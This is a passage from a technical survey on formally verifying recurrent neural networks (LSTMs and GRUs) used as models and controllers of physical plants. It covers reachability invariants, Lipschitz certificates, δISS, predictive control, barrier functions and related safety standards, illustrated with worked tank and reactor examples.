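Jacoby and colleagues proposed an alternative to unrolling whose cost depends much less on the horizon. Consider their toy network with one ReLU unit,

v⁺ = max(0, v + u)

which starts at v = 0 and receives inputs between −3 and 3. We guess that v ≤ 3t after t steps. The guess is true at the start, and if v ≤ 3t at one step, then v ≤ 3t + 3 at the next. After five steps, v is therefore at most 15, and an output of 16 is impossible. The proof needs only one copy of the network, with the time t as an extra input.

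Their tool automates this reasoning. It assumes that each memory value lies between two straight lines in t, searches for suitable slopes, and uses a feed-forward verifier to check that the lines remain valid from one step to the next. It took 2.5 seconds on the 180-step problem that unrolling couldn't solve in a day. The main experiment used six speaker-recognition networks with about 220 neurons each, of which at most eight per recurrent layer had a memory. Across 2,850 robustness questions with horizons of up to 20 steps, the tool found 1,919 proofs, with a median time of about five seconds, and left the other 931 cases open.

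Bounds that rise linearly in t don't give a constant bound for all time. The toy network has no constant bound, because an input held at 3 raises v by 3 at every step. But many recurrent networks level off while the linear bounds keep rising. Consistent with this, Jacoby and colleagues found fewer proofs for longer horizons. An invariant with constant limits, such as the set |c| ≤ c̄ from the gate bounds, avoids this problem. This bound holds at every step and covers LSTMs, which Jacoby and colleagues left for future work. However, it is a box, so it can't capture relations between the components of c.

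### Lipschitz certificates

One can also bound how far the outputs move when the inputs change, rather than enclosing the outputs directly. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute a Lipschitz constant L for simple tanh networks over a horizon of N steps. Changing the initial state and the N inputs by a total Euclidean distance d then changes the output at step N by at most L·d.

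Their proof uses the fact that the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1. If the argument of a unit changes by Δv and its value by Δφ, then

Δφ · (Δv − Δφ) ≥ 0

Unrolling gives one such inequality for each unit and step. The method then looks for the smallest ρ, and for nonnegative weights t_j on these inequalities, such that

‖Δy‖² − ρ d² + Σ t_j Δφ_j (Δv_j − Δφ_j) ≤ 0

for all possible changes. The sum is never negative, so ‖Δy‖² can't exceed ρd², and L = √ρ is a valid constant. Finding ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. The method doesn't carry over directly to LSTMs and GRUs, because a product of a gate and a state does not satisfy a slope inequality of this kind.

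Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 networks on a simulated system of three water tanks and compared their certificates with the most sensitive cases a gradient search could find. The certified constant was less than 1% above the search result for one step and about 30% above it for long sequences of up to 100 steps. Ten million random pairs of inputs gave much lower values than the search, and the gap widened with sequence length. Restricting the inputs to the range from −1 to 1 tightened the certificates by only 1.1% on average.

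A certificate covers N steps, and L may grow with N. The water tank x⁺ = 0.9x + u shows when it doesn't. Its constant for N steps is

L = √(1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … + 0.9^(2N))

which never exceeds 2.3. If the drain removed nothing, the factor would be 1 instead of 0.9 and L would be √(N + 1). With a factor of 1.1, L would reach about 33,000 after 100 steps. Bounded outputs don't prevent this growth. In the one-bit memory with r = 4, two initial states on opposite sides of zero end up 0.71 apart in h, however close together they were, so no single L can work for all horizons.

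Hamelbeck and Schiffer ensured their networks were stable by keeping the norm of the recurrent matrix below 1. They also write that training methods for ISS or incremental ISS (δISS) guarantee a finite constant. But ISS alone doesn't guarantee one, since some ISS networks have two resting points under a constant input. δISS without an exponential rate doesn't guarantee one either. The earlier example x⁺ = tanh(x + u) is δISS, but near zero it barely shrinks small errors, and L is again √(N + 1), which grows without bound with N. The LSTM test of Terzi and colleagues does provide an exponential rate.

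A constant L also doesn't give a constant enclosure of the outputs, because d measures the change over the whole sequence. Suppose the tank starts empty and its inputs can be anything between −1 and 1. Over N steps, the distance d from zero input can be as large as √N. The resulting bound on the level is 23 after 100 steps and 229 after 10,000, although the level never passes 10. The δISS inequality avoids this growth by using the largest difference in any single step.

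### From a finite horizon to all time

If the network is δISS, a computation over N steps can cover an unlimited period. Let X be an invariant set that contains zero and all initial states, and let the input take any value within its limits at each step. Any of the enclosure methods can then be used to compute a set Y that contains every output the network can produce N steps after starting from zero.

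Now consider the output at any time k ≥ N. At time k − N, the state was somewhere in X. Imagine a second run that starts from zero at that moment and receives the same inputs. After N steps, its output lies in Y. By δISS, the two states are then at most β(R, N) apart, where R is the largest norm of any state in X. The real output is therefore within

‖C‖ · β(R, N)

of Y. This margin does not depend on k, so it holds for every time from N on. The outputs before step N need their own enclosure, computed from the actual initial states, and together the two computations cover all time.

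For the seven-unit reactor network, R is about 7.2 and the bound is multiplied by 0.951 at each step. If ‖C‖ is 1, the margin falls below 0.01 after 132 steps, or 22 minutes of plant time. The one-bit memory shows why the argument needs δISS. With zero input, a run that starts from zero stays there, so Y contains only zero for every N, even though the real state can remain at c = 0.89 forever.

If we start the enclosure from all of X instead of from zero, we don't need δISS. The state at time k − N is in X, so the resulting set covers all later outputs without an added margin. For the one-bit memory, this set correctly includes both resting points. If the network is δISS, little of the initial uncertainty remains after N steps, provided the enclosure itself is tight.

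Convergence also limits how much excess an enclosure accumulates. If one step shrinks distances by a factor κ < 1 and enclosing the result adds an excess of at most δ, the total excess never exceeds δ/(1 − κ), which is about 20δ for the reactor network. The box around the unit with r = −4 fails because the excess it adds grows with the box. Following c alone gives a much tighter bound. The distance between two runs with equal inputs halves at every step after the first, and an input of size 0.1 moves c by at most 0.05 per step. If the unit starts from zero and its inputs never exceed 0.1, |c| therefore stays below 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 + … = 0.1 at all times, while the best bound interval arithmetic can prove is 0.913.

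The finite computation is still the limiting step for practical LSTMs. The reactor network would need 132 steps over the full input range, while the LSTM experiments by Ko et al. and Ryou et al. covered about 15 steps and small changes to the input. Reaching the same margin in 14 steps would require a decay factor of about 0.62 instead of 0.951. A network whose memory fades this quickly would be a poor model of a reactor that takes 30 to 40 samples to respond.

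## Stable recurrent models inside a predictive controller

In model predictive control (MPC), a computer uses a model of the plant to choose the plant's inputs. At each step it looks for the sequence of future inputs with the best predicted outcome over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and applies only the first input. At the next step it takes a new measurement and plans again. Terzi and colleagues built such a controller around their seven-unit LSTM for the pH reactor. Every 10 seconds the controller plans the next ten valve settings, which cover 100 seconds.

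### Estimating a state that no sensor measures

Each plan has to start from the present values of c and h, which no sensor can measure because they have no physical counterpart. The reactor's sensor measures only the pH, while the network's state has 14 entries, so an algorithm called an observer estimates the state from the inputs and outputs.

The simplest observer is a copy of the network that receives the same inputs as the plant. If the plant behaves exactly like the network, the plant and the copy differ only in their initial states, and incremental ISS (δISS) makes them converge. Suppose the plant is the one-unit example with w = r = 1, resting at c = 0.874 with the input held at 1. If the copy starts from zero, its error in c falls from 0.874 to 0.493, 0.270 and 0.145 in the first three steps.

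Terzi and colleagues also use the measured output y. Their observer adds a correction L(y − ŷ) to the argument of each gate, where ŷ is the copy's output and each gate has its own matrix L. Because y − ŷ = C(h − ĥ), the corrections replace R_f with R_f − L_f C in the error bound, and likewise for the other two gates. The observer converges if the matrix of the δISS test remains Schur stable after these replacements, with gate bounds that allow for the corrections. Setting every L to zero always meets this condition, and an optimiser searches for better values.

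For the reactor network, observer gains can improve the error bound only slightly, because training had already pushed the recurrent gate matrices almost to zero and the observer does not correct the candidate. Even gains that cancelled the gate matrices completely would lower the spectral radius only from 0.951 to 0.944, shortening the half-life of the error bound from 14 steps to 12.

### A terminal cost from the δISS test

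For a given set-point, the controller first computes a resting point of the network whose output equals the set-point. Call its state x̄, with parts c̄ and h̄ (here c̄ is a target, not the bound on c), and its input ū. The controller then minimises

J = Σ [‖x − x̄‖² + 5(u − ū)²] + ΔᵀPΔ

where the sum runs over the steps of the horizon and Δ contains the two distances ‖c − c̄‖ and ‖h − h̄‖ at its end. The last term is the terminal cost. It stands for everything that happens after the horizon, which matters here because the reactor's response lasts much longer than the ten steps of the horizon.

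The matrix P comes from the δISS test. Suppose the input stays at ū after the horizon. The resting point is itself a run with input ū, so at every further step Δ is at most A_δ times its previous value. Adding up the squares of these bounds over all future steps gives

P = I + A_δᵀA_δ + (A_δ²)ᵀA_δ² + …

and the sum is finite because A_δ is Schur stable. Terzi and colleagues require a P slightly larger than this. For the reactor network the rows of the sum are about (10.7, 2.6) and (2.6, 1.7), so a deviation in c at the end of the horizon counts about 11 times as much as the same deviation at an earlier step.

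With this P, the terminal cost is at least the cost of holding ū forever, which is enough to prove that the loop is stable. At the next step, the controller could keep the rest of its old plan and append ū. This plan would cost less than the old one by at least the cost of the step just completed, and the new optimal plan costs no more than this. The optimal cost therefore falls until the state reaches x̄, so it serves as a Lyapunov function. Errors in the estimated state disturb this comparison, but the disturbance fades exponentially as the observer converges.

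Many predictive controllers also need a terminal constraint, which forces every plan to end in a region where a simple backup strategy works. Here the backup strategy is to hold ū, and δISS makes it work from anywhere in the invariant set.

The theorem assumes that the plant behaves exactly like the LSTM. If it does, an engineer could also reach the set-point by setting the valve to ū and waiting. Feedback should get there faster, but the theorem guarantees only convergence.

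### The pH reactor in closed loop

Terzi and colleagues tested the controller on the simulated reactor, with set-points of pH 7, 8, 6.5, 6 and 7.5. The controller followed the set-points and kept the valve within its limits, holding it at the upper limit for a while around 2,000 seconds. The observer's output agreed with the reactor's except near pH 8, where a constant gap remained. Terzi and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in gain, meaning that the same change of input changes the network's output and the reactor's by different amounts. A controller that steers the estimate to the set-point leaves the reactor off target by that gap.

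The simulator is not an LSTM, so the loop tolerated a model mismatch that the theorem assumes away. This is encouraging, but it was one run on the simulator that had also produced the training data. The optimiser enforces the input limits by construction, and there were no output limits. Terzi and colleagues report no comparison with a network trained without the stability penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether δISS made any difference.

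### Putting a number on the mismatch

To allow for model-plant mismatch, Terzi and colleagues add a disturbance w to the network's output:

y = Ch + b_y + w

Any plant fits this equation, because w is the network's error when it receives the same inputs as the plant. The real assumption is that w is bounded, which holds whenever the plant's output is bounded, because an LSTM's output always is.

Terzi and colleagues propose estimating the bound with the scenario approach, by running the plant and the network on random inputs and recording the largest difference. They only sketch this procedure and give no value for the reactor. On real equipment, 1,375 runs of 2,000 samples each, the length used in their dataset, would take 318 days. With only 20 new runs, as many as the whole dataset contains, up to half of all future runs could exceed the estimated bound, even if we accept the same one-in-a-million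 chance that the guarantee fails. A simulator can produce the runs quickly, but the result then describes the mismatch between the network and the simulator.

The disturbance also affects the observer. Since w is part of y, the corrections L(y − ŷ) keep altering the gates even when the estimated state is right. The estimation error therefore settles in a set around zero instead of vanishing, and the size of that set depends on the bound on w.

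### Tightened output limits

Limits on the output are harder to guarantee than limits on the input, because the controller chooses the input but only predicts the output. In *Robust constrained nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gated Recurrent Unit model*, Schimperna and Magni (2023) handle this by having the controller plan against stricter limits than the real ones. If a tank's level must stay below 2 metres, the predicted level must stay below 2 metres minus three margins. The first covers w, the second covers the current error in the estimated state, and the third covers estimation errors that arise before the predicted step.

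The last two margins depend on δISS. Because errors in the state fade at a known rate, the margins converge as the prediction extends further ahead. Without a decay rate, the margins could grow until no plan satisfied the tightened limits. The design again needs a terminal constraint, since holding ū brings the state to its target but might violate an output limit on the way.

If w never exceeds its assumed bound and a few further inequalities hold, the design guarantees that the output stays within its limits and that a feasible plan at one step implies a feasible plan at the next (recursive feasibility). The loop is also ISS with respect to w, so its state ends up near the target, though not necessarily at it.

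Schimperna and Magni tested this on a simulated four-tank system with a 20-unit GRU, a horizon of 15 steps and limits of 0 to 2 metres on the lower two tanks. The levels followed the set-points with a small lasting error. For the bound on w they used the largest error in 2,500 test steps, which was 0.12 on the normalised scale. The optimised observer gains had norms of only 0.002 and 0.003. An output error of 0.12 therefore shifts a gate by less than 0.0001, so the observer is in practice a copy of the network running beside the plant.

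The guarantee is only as reliable as the value of 0.12. The test data are a single sequence of about 17 hours, and a second independent sequence of the same kind would have an even chance of containing a larger error. The controller may also choose inputs unlike the random steps in the test data.

### Removing the lasting error

In *Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023), Schimperna and Magni extend the LSTM controller so that the lasting error disappears. Their observer estimates a slowly changing output disturbance d along with c and h, using

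d̂⁺ = d̂ + L_d (y − ŷ)

where ŷ now includes d̂. The controller then recomputes its target so that the network's output plus d̂ equals the set-point.

Suppose the plant is the one-unit example, but its sensor shows h + 0.05. For a set-point of 0.30, the ordinary controller steers h to 0.30, and the sensor shows 0.35. With the extended observer, d̂ gradually rises to 0.05, so the controller lowers its target for h to 0.25, and the sensor shows 0.30.

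This works even if the true mismatch isn't a constant added to the output. Once the loop has settled, d̂ has stopped changing, so y must equal ŷ. The controller has also brought ŷ to the set-point, so y is there too. The argument requires that the loop settles and that the necessary correction is smaller than the observer's cap on d̂.

Schimperna and Magni prove two results. The first covers an LSTM with a bounded, slowly changing disturbance on its output. If the set-point also changes slowly and the observer gains are small enough, the output stays within its limits, and the loop converges once the disturbance and set-point become constant. The second guarantees zero lasting error for the real plant, but it assumes that the loop converges and that the plant's output stays within its limits.

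Their test used a five-unit LSTM with a fit of 94.0%, a horizon of five steps and pH limits of 6 and 9. They assumed that d stays below 0.1, or 5% of the output's range, and changes by at most 0.000043 per step. At that rate, d would take about six and a half hours to rise from zero to its maximum. Even under these assumptions, the margins, once settled, restrict the guarantee to set-points between 6.49 and 8.51, about two thirds of the permitted range.

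In simulations that used the LSTM as the plant, the controller usually coped with faster set-point changes than the theorem allows. But when the set-point changed too abruptly, the optimisation sometimes had no solution, and the controller then planned without the output limits. A plant operator would want to know that this fallback removes the limits when they are hardest to meet.

Schimperna and Magni then applied the controller to a simulation of the reactor's physical equations, which they call the real plant. They had not estimated the model error, so they treated the error bounds as tuning parameters. With L_d = 0.01, the lasting error took very long to disappear, as the equation for d̂ predicts. Once the estimate of h is right, the error in d̂ shrinks by 1% per step, so it takes over 11 minutes to halve. With L_d = 0.1, the error in d̂ halves in about a minute. The loop recovered much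 faster, but the guaranteed range of set-points shrank to 6.57–8.43.

Some of this conservatism comes from bounding the estimation error in advance. *Robust output feedback model predictive control using online estimation bounds* (2021) instead computes the bounds from recent data during operation, which can make the margins smaller. In *Estimation and MPC control based on gated recurrent unit neural networks*, Masero, Bonassi and colleagues (2024) let disturbances act on both the state and the output of a GRU. Their controller rejects unknown disturbances that stay constant between jumps, and they tested it on a simulated chemical process.

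All of these closed-loop tests on process plants ran in simulation. The shrink-tunnel LSTM in *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* was trained on data from a real oven, but no controller used its predictions. Recurrent models have also been used to control robots with soft bodies, as in *Learning-based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of Articulated Soft Robots* (2024).

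### Plants that a δISS model cannot represent

Because a δISS network has only one resting point for each constant input, it cannot represent an unstable plant or one with several resting points. Take the plant

x⁺ = 2 tanh(x) + u

with output x. Without input, it moves away from zero and settles near 1.92 or −1.92, depending on where it starts. A δISS model settles at a single value, so for at least one of the two resting points it is wrong by 1.92 or more. More training data can't fix this, and an output disturbance large enough to cover the error would leave the controller little room to plan.

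Schimperna and Magni acknowledge this limit and suggest an inner control loop that makes the plant δISS before anyone models it. For the plant above, the inner loop could apply u = v − 1.5x, where v is the new input left to the predictive controller. The stabilised plant is

x⁺ = 2 tanh(x) − 1.5x + v

While |x| is at most 0.88, the slope of tanh lies between 0.5 and 1, so the slope of the whole right-hand side lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two runs with the same v then at least halves at each step. A δISS network can model the plant in this region, provided v is small enough to keep the state there. But if v = 0 and x starts beyond about 4, each correction overshoots further than the last and the state diverges.

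Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties*, turn this idea into a general design method. They choose the observer and feedback gains so that the closed loop is δISS, everywhere or within a region, without placing a stability condition on the model. As in the example, they restrict the activation functions to a range where their slope stays above some minimum. A higher minimum makes suitable gains easier to find but shrinks the region. Under mild assumptions, suitable gains always exist if the region is small enough. To enlarge the set of starting states, they replace the fixed feedback with a predictive controller that uses it as a backup. Their models are recurrent networks with sigmoid-shaped activation functions but no gates, so the method doesn't cover LSTMs.

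*Development of a velocity form for a class of RNNs* (Ravasio, Abdulaziz and colleagues, 2025) presents a second design that also removes the lasting error. The controller uses the step-to-step changes in state and input, along with the distance of the output from the set-point. All of these should go to zero whatever the resting point is, so the controller never has to compute x̄ and ū from an inaccurate model. A constant sensor error also cancels, because it doesn't affect the change in the output. Each set-point must have a unique resting point, but this point may be unstable. Both designs were tested on a simulated pH reactor.

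These results qualify De Carli and colleagues' claim that formal stability is a prerequisite for ensuring the safety of MPC controllers. The model must be stable if the controller's backup strategy holds the input constant, but a controller that uses a stabilising feedback as its backup can work with an unstable model.

### Recurrent networks as controllers

A recurrent network can also be the controller, receiving measurements and returning the plant's input. The network's own stability then doesn't guarantee that the closed loop is stable. The tank from the beginning, x⁺ = 0.9x + u, is an example if x is now the measured deviation from the desired level and the controller has one unit, with h⁺ = tanh(x) and u = −2h. The controller is δISS because its state depends only on the previous step's measurement, and the tank is δISS too. But near zero, the eigenvalues of the loop have absolute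 value √2, or about 1.41. The controller reacts too strongly to a measurement that is already one step old, so small deviations grow into a permanent oscillation.

The guarantee has to cover the whole loop, as it does in the design of Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues. Their observer updates a state estimate using sigmoid-shaped functions, and a gain matrix converts that estimate into the plant's input. Together, the observer and gain matrix form a recurrent network that acts as a controller, with weights found by solving matrix inequalities rather than by training. If disturbances and measurement noise stay within known bounds, the controller brings the output close to a constant set-point from any starting state in the guaranteed region. Like the LSTM results, this guarantee assumes that the network model and the bounded disturbances together describe the plant.

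*Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* studies a loop in which a GRU acts as a virtual sensor, estimating a quantity for use in feedback. The paper also discusses integral quadratic constraints, which describe a nonlinear function by inequalities between its inputs and outputs. Stability tests based on these constraints are less conservative than the norm-based tests, but the version the paper cites covers only simple recurrent networks without gates.

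## From a bounded network output to a safe system

Take the three-metre tank again, with a safe set of 0 to 2.8 metres and a network whose reachable levels run from 0.4 to 2.5 metres. The network passes the safety verification, so it never predicts an overflow. To conclude that the tank itself never overflows, an engineer needs five premises:

1. The network's output is bounded.
2. The bound lies inside the safe set.
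3. The inputs in operation belong to the class that the engineer examined.
4. The network's error against the plant is bounded, and the design allows for it.
5. The guarantee survives when the network becomes part of a control loop.

Only the first holds for every LSTM. The others depend on the weights, the plant and the way the operators run it.

### A bounded output

The bound from the output weights requires no stability condition, as shown earlier. But it applies to the network's equations, and the program that controls the plant may not match them exactly. Engineers often round the weights to fit the network on small hardware, which produces a slightly different network with different bounds. In space, radiation can also flip a bit in memory. An output weight of 0.5, stored in the usual 32-bit floating-point format, becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ if its highest exponent bit flips.

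ECSS (2024), the European standards body for space systems, addresses both problems in its machine learning handbook. It suggests retesting the network after any such compression, simulating bit flips, and combining the outputs of several copies by voting. An engineer can also clip the output to its computed range, so this premise is easy to defend.

### A bound inside the safe set

In the handbook, verification succeeds if an enclosure of the outputs stays inside the system's safe zone. This works only if the enclosure can separate safe outputs from unsafe ones, which a ball around zero often can't. Suppose a vessel normally runs at 70 °C and must stay below 80 °C, and the network predicts deviations from 70 °C. A ball of radius 20 °C could come from a network that predicts overheating to 90 °C or from one that predicts harmless cooling to 50 °C.

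A radius of 8 doesn't guarantee safety, because the temperature could still jump from 62 °C to 78 °C in one step and crack the vessel. If the vessel also has to cool below 65 °C within ten minutes of an alarm, the bound doesn't ensure that either, because the temperature could stay at 78 °C and remain inside the ball.

Each of these requirements needs its own calculation. An interval with a separate upper limit handles the first. For the rate of change, the engineer can treat y⁺ − y = C(h⁺ − h) as a second output and enclose it with the same methods. For the deadline, the engineer can enclose the outputs from the tenth minute on under the emergency input. δISS helps here because it bounds how fast the state approaches the new resting point, which a fixed ball does not.

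A network can also pass this check because an engineer clips every predicted level at 2.8 metres. All predictions then lie in the safe set, but the water rises as before. When the network is a model of the plant, the check can exclude absurd predictions, but it can't make the plant safe.

### Inputs outside the examined class

Equipment limits can keep real inputs within the admissible range. But the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), warns that simple input limits are unlikely to detect gaps in the training data. For example, the data for an oven might include full heat and a stopped fan, but never both at once.

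Such gaps don't invalidate the bound on the network's output if the engineer has computed an enclosure for every input sequence within the range. Clipping the inputs before they reach the network keeps them within that range. However, the predictions are less accurate in a gap. If a flow of 12 litres a minute enters the network as 10, the output stays within its bound but corresponds to a flow of 10.

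The plant may also have inputs that the network never receives. In the pH reactor of Bonassi and colleagues, the network's only input is the alkaline stream, and the acid and buffer streams are disturbances. If the acid flow doubles, the pH changes while the network's input stays normal. Defending the premise about inputs therefore shifts much of the difficulty to the premise about the network's error.

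### A model that can't predict a runaway

Consider a plant that amplifies its own deviations:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with |u| ≤ 1

An engineer records data while x stays between −4 and 4, and uses the data to train an LSTM whose output can't exceed 6. If x later reaches 5.1, even the strongest correction, u = −1, results in 5.12 at the next step, and the distance above 5 keeps growing by 20% per step. After 30 steps x is about 29, and after 50 steps about 915. The network still predicts at most 6, so its error eventually exceeds any margin, however stable the network is.

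No real plant's state grows forever, so the error of any bounded model is finite. But the tank's level stops at three metres because the water spills over the rim, which is the accident the engineer wanted to prevent. A finite error may also be too large to use. With real levels between 0 and 3 metres and predictions between 0.4 and 2.5, the error could be as large as 2.6 metres. Subtracting this from the limit of 2.8 leaves 0.2 metres, which is below every level the network can predict, so a predictive controller would find no acceptable plan.

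A usable error bound therefore has to come from data, and it has the weaknesses described for predictive control. A better defence is to compare predictions with measurements during operation and switch to a backup controller when they disagree. The switch has to happen early enough for the backup to work. In the example, a backup that applies u = −1 from x = 4.9 brings the plant back below 4 in 13 steps, but it fails from x = 5.1. TR 5469 says the decision to switch should also ensure that a safe state is still reachable, because inertia or instability may carry the system into danger even after the switch.

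### A bounded controller in the loop

Now suppose that the LSTM is the controller and its output u is limited to between −1 and 1. The same plant escapes from any start above 5, because 1.2x − 1 is greater than x whenever x is greater than 5. No controller with this limit could prevent this, however good the network is.

*Ball on a beam* (2010) studies a mechanical counterpart, in which a motor with limited power has to keep a ball from rolling off a curved beam. The linearised system has two unstable eigenvalues. The motor can bring the unstable part of the state back only from within a bounded region, and a suitable feedback law can cover as much of that region as desired, short of the whole.

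Bounded controllers can be safe, but the proof has to include the plant. If u is −x clipped to [−1, 1], the plant returns to zero from every start between −5 and 5. An engineer can look for such a region by combining the plant and controller into a single system with no outside input, as *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) does. *RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification* (2023) encloses the reachable states of a steering system with a recurrent controller, for road curvatures that were not in the training data. This kind of result supports a safety claim more directly than a bound on the steering command does, because it concerns the system's state, but it still relies on a model of the car.

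### What boundedness does provide

A bounded model's predictions can't grow without limit. Suppose an engineer fits a linear model to a stable plant, and noise in the data causes an eigenvalue of 0.99 to be estimated as 1.01. Over 2,000 simulation steps, the model can multiply an initial error by more than 400 million. An LSTM's predictions may also be wrong, but they stay on a scale that a controller can work with.

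If the plant's output is bounded too, robust design methods can start from a finite error bound, which measurements can then reduce to a useful size.

Boundedness also keeps an LSTM controller's commands within a known range, no matter what a broken sensor sends the controller. If the plant is stable, its state stays bounded too. For example, the water tank from the beginning, x⁺ = 0.9x + u, never rises above 10 cm from an empty start if |u| ≤ 1, even if the commands are wrong. But this protection depends on the ISS of the tank, not of the network, and clipping the commands would provide it too.

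### A stable system that crosses a limit

Safety and stability are different requirements even when the model is perfect. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) traces the distinction to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Safety means that bad things never happen, and staying inside an invariant set is one form of it. Liveness means that good things eventually happen, such as convergence to a resting point.

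The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), used earlier to show that a stable state can grow before it decays, also describes two water tanks. Each loses half its water every minute, and the upper tank, which has four times the floor area, drains into the lower one. If a is the lower level and b the upper one, both in metres, then

a⁺ = 0.5a + 2b

b⁺ = 0.5b

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the tanks always end up empty. But if the upper tank starts at 1 metre and the lower one is empty, the lower level is 2 metres a minute later, so a lower tank 1.8 metres tall overflows before the tanks empty. A perfect network model of these tanks would be δISS and would predict the overflow correctly.

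The set a ≤ 1.8 contains all the levels that the lower tank can hold, but it isn't invariant. The tanks never overflow exactly when they start with

a ≤ 1.8 and a/2 + 2b ≤ 1.8

These two conditions define an invariant set inside the safe set. Starting from any other state leads to an overflow, even if both levels are acceptable at first. Engineers therefore look for an invariant subset of the safe set rather than only checking whether the present state is acceptable.

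### Barrier functions

A barrier function does for safety what a Lyapunov function does for stability. It is a margin m(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. In the 1940s, Nagumo proved for continuous time that such a set is invariant exactly when m doesn't decrease at any point of the edge, under mild conditions on m. Ames and colleagues extend the condition to the whole set:

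dm/dt ≥ −α(m)

where α is strictly increasing and zero at zero. The margin may shrink while it is large, but it has to shrink more and more slowly as the state approaches the edge. A function m is a control barrier function if some available input always satisfies this inequality.

In discrete time the state can jump past the limit in one step, so the condition has to constrain the next state. One version is m(x⁺) ≥ m(x)/2. Take the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u again, with an upper limit of 4 and m(x) = 4 − x. At x = 3 the margin is 1, so the next state may be at most 3.5, which requires u ≤ −0.1. If a neural controller outputs u = 0.3, a safety filter replaces it with −0.1, the nearest permitted value. If the controller outputs −0.6, which would hold the state at 3, the filter passes it unchanged. The filter requires the plant's equation and a measurement of x, but not the network's weights.

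The input limit also determines which safe sets are possible. At x = 4, the filter needs u ≤ −0.8, which is within the input limit. If the safe set extended to x = 6, the filter would need u ≤ −1.2 at that edge, which is beyond the input limit, so no controller could make that set invariant.

A Lyapunov function can also prove safety if one of its level sets lies inside the safe set. Ames and colleagues consider this too restrictive because it makes every smaller level set invariant as well. In the example, a controller that reduces |x| at every step would keep the state below 4 but would prevent the operator from holding the state at 3.

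The two properties are still closely related. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) points out that an asymptotically stable set is always invariant. In the other direction, Liu (2020) proves in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* that every robustly safe system has a barrier function in the form of a Lyapunov function for the stability of a set. It therefore matters which set is stable. For the two tanks, the resting point is stable but the set a ≤ 1.8 is not. The stability theorems for LSTMs concern sets of c and h, which are values the network computes, not tank levels.

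### Input-to-state safety

Disturbances can push a system out of a set that would otherwise be invariant. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, therefore adapt the idea of ISS. A safe set is input-to-state safe if, for every disturbance d up to some size, the larger set

m(x) + γ(max |d|) ≥ 0

is invariant, where γ is of class K. The state may leave the original set, but only by an amount that depends on the disturbance and vanishes with it.

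Their example is the continuous-time system dx/dt = −x + x²u with the limit x ≤ 2. With u = 0 and no disturbance, x never exceeds the limit. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to u when x is 2, x grows to infinity in about 0.7 time units. They prevent this with the controller u = −x², which keeps x below 2 + d²/4, or 2.25 for a disturbance of 1. That bound is conservative, since x stays within the limit of 2 for disturbances of up to 4.5.

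However, the repaired controller shows that a system can be safe without being stable. Without any disturbance, x now follows dx/dt = −x − x⁴, so if x starts below −1, it falls towards minus infinity. It never violates the limit x ≤ 2. If very negative values are dangerous, the safe set also needs a lower limit.

For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, suppose a disturbance of up to 0.1 adds to the next state. The filter with the limit 4 then keeps the state below 4.2. If 4 is a hard limit, the engineer can set the filter to 3.8 instead. The same calculation applies when the filter uses a network to predict the next state with an error of at most 0.1, so this is one way to cover the network's error and the closed loop in the same proof. But with the filter at 4, disturbances above 1/7 can push the state into a region from which even u = −1 can't bring it back.

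Robotics researchers use this idea because real machines don't execute commands exactly. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) notes that unmodelled effects may invalidate the safety guarantee of an ordinary control barrier function. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the enlarged set to humanoid robots.

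### What standards and guidance ask for

TR 5469, which gives guidance on using AI in safety-related systems, comes closest to the argument of this section. For systems with dynamics, it describes limits on the controller's output as usually inappropriate, because safety depends on the system's state, which doesn't respond instantly to a change of input. It suggests barrier functions and invariant sets instead, with a switch to a conventional stabilising controller if one is available. It also recommends considering a backup built without AI, or several different networks whose outputs are combined. These recommendations concern the system around the network more than the network's own stability.

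Ladkin, an engineer who critiques the report using adaptive control as an example, calls it an open question how to verify machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications. ISO and IEC are also preparing a technical specification with the same title as the report, *Artificial intelligence – Functional safety and AI systems*. Its guidance part is meant to cover both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. The part with examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed its comment period on 11 April 2026.

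The ECSS handbook treats the robustness of a closed loop containing a neural network as a separate verification problem from bounding the network's output and from checking its robustness to changed inputs. It recommends weighing formal proofs against a safety cage, a conventional component that restricts what the network can do. It also advises using formal methods with care and confirming the results by sampling, because verification is difficult for all but trivial networks.

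In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives guidance in its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) for machine learning that assists people or makes decisions under human oversight. EASA wants developers to define the conditions a machine-learning component is designed for, called its operational design domain, which corresponds to the premise about inputs. But according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. A developer who submitted a stability proof or an enclosure as evidence would therefore have to argue for its relevance case by case.
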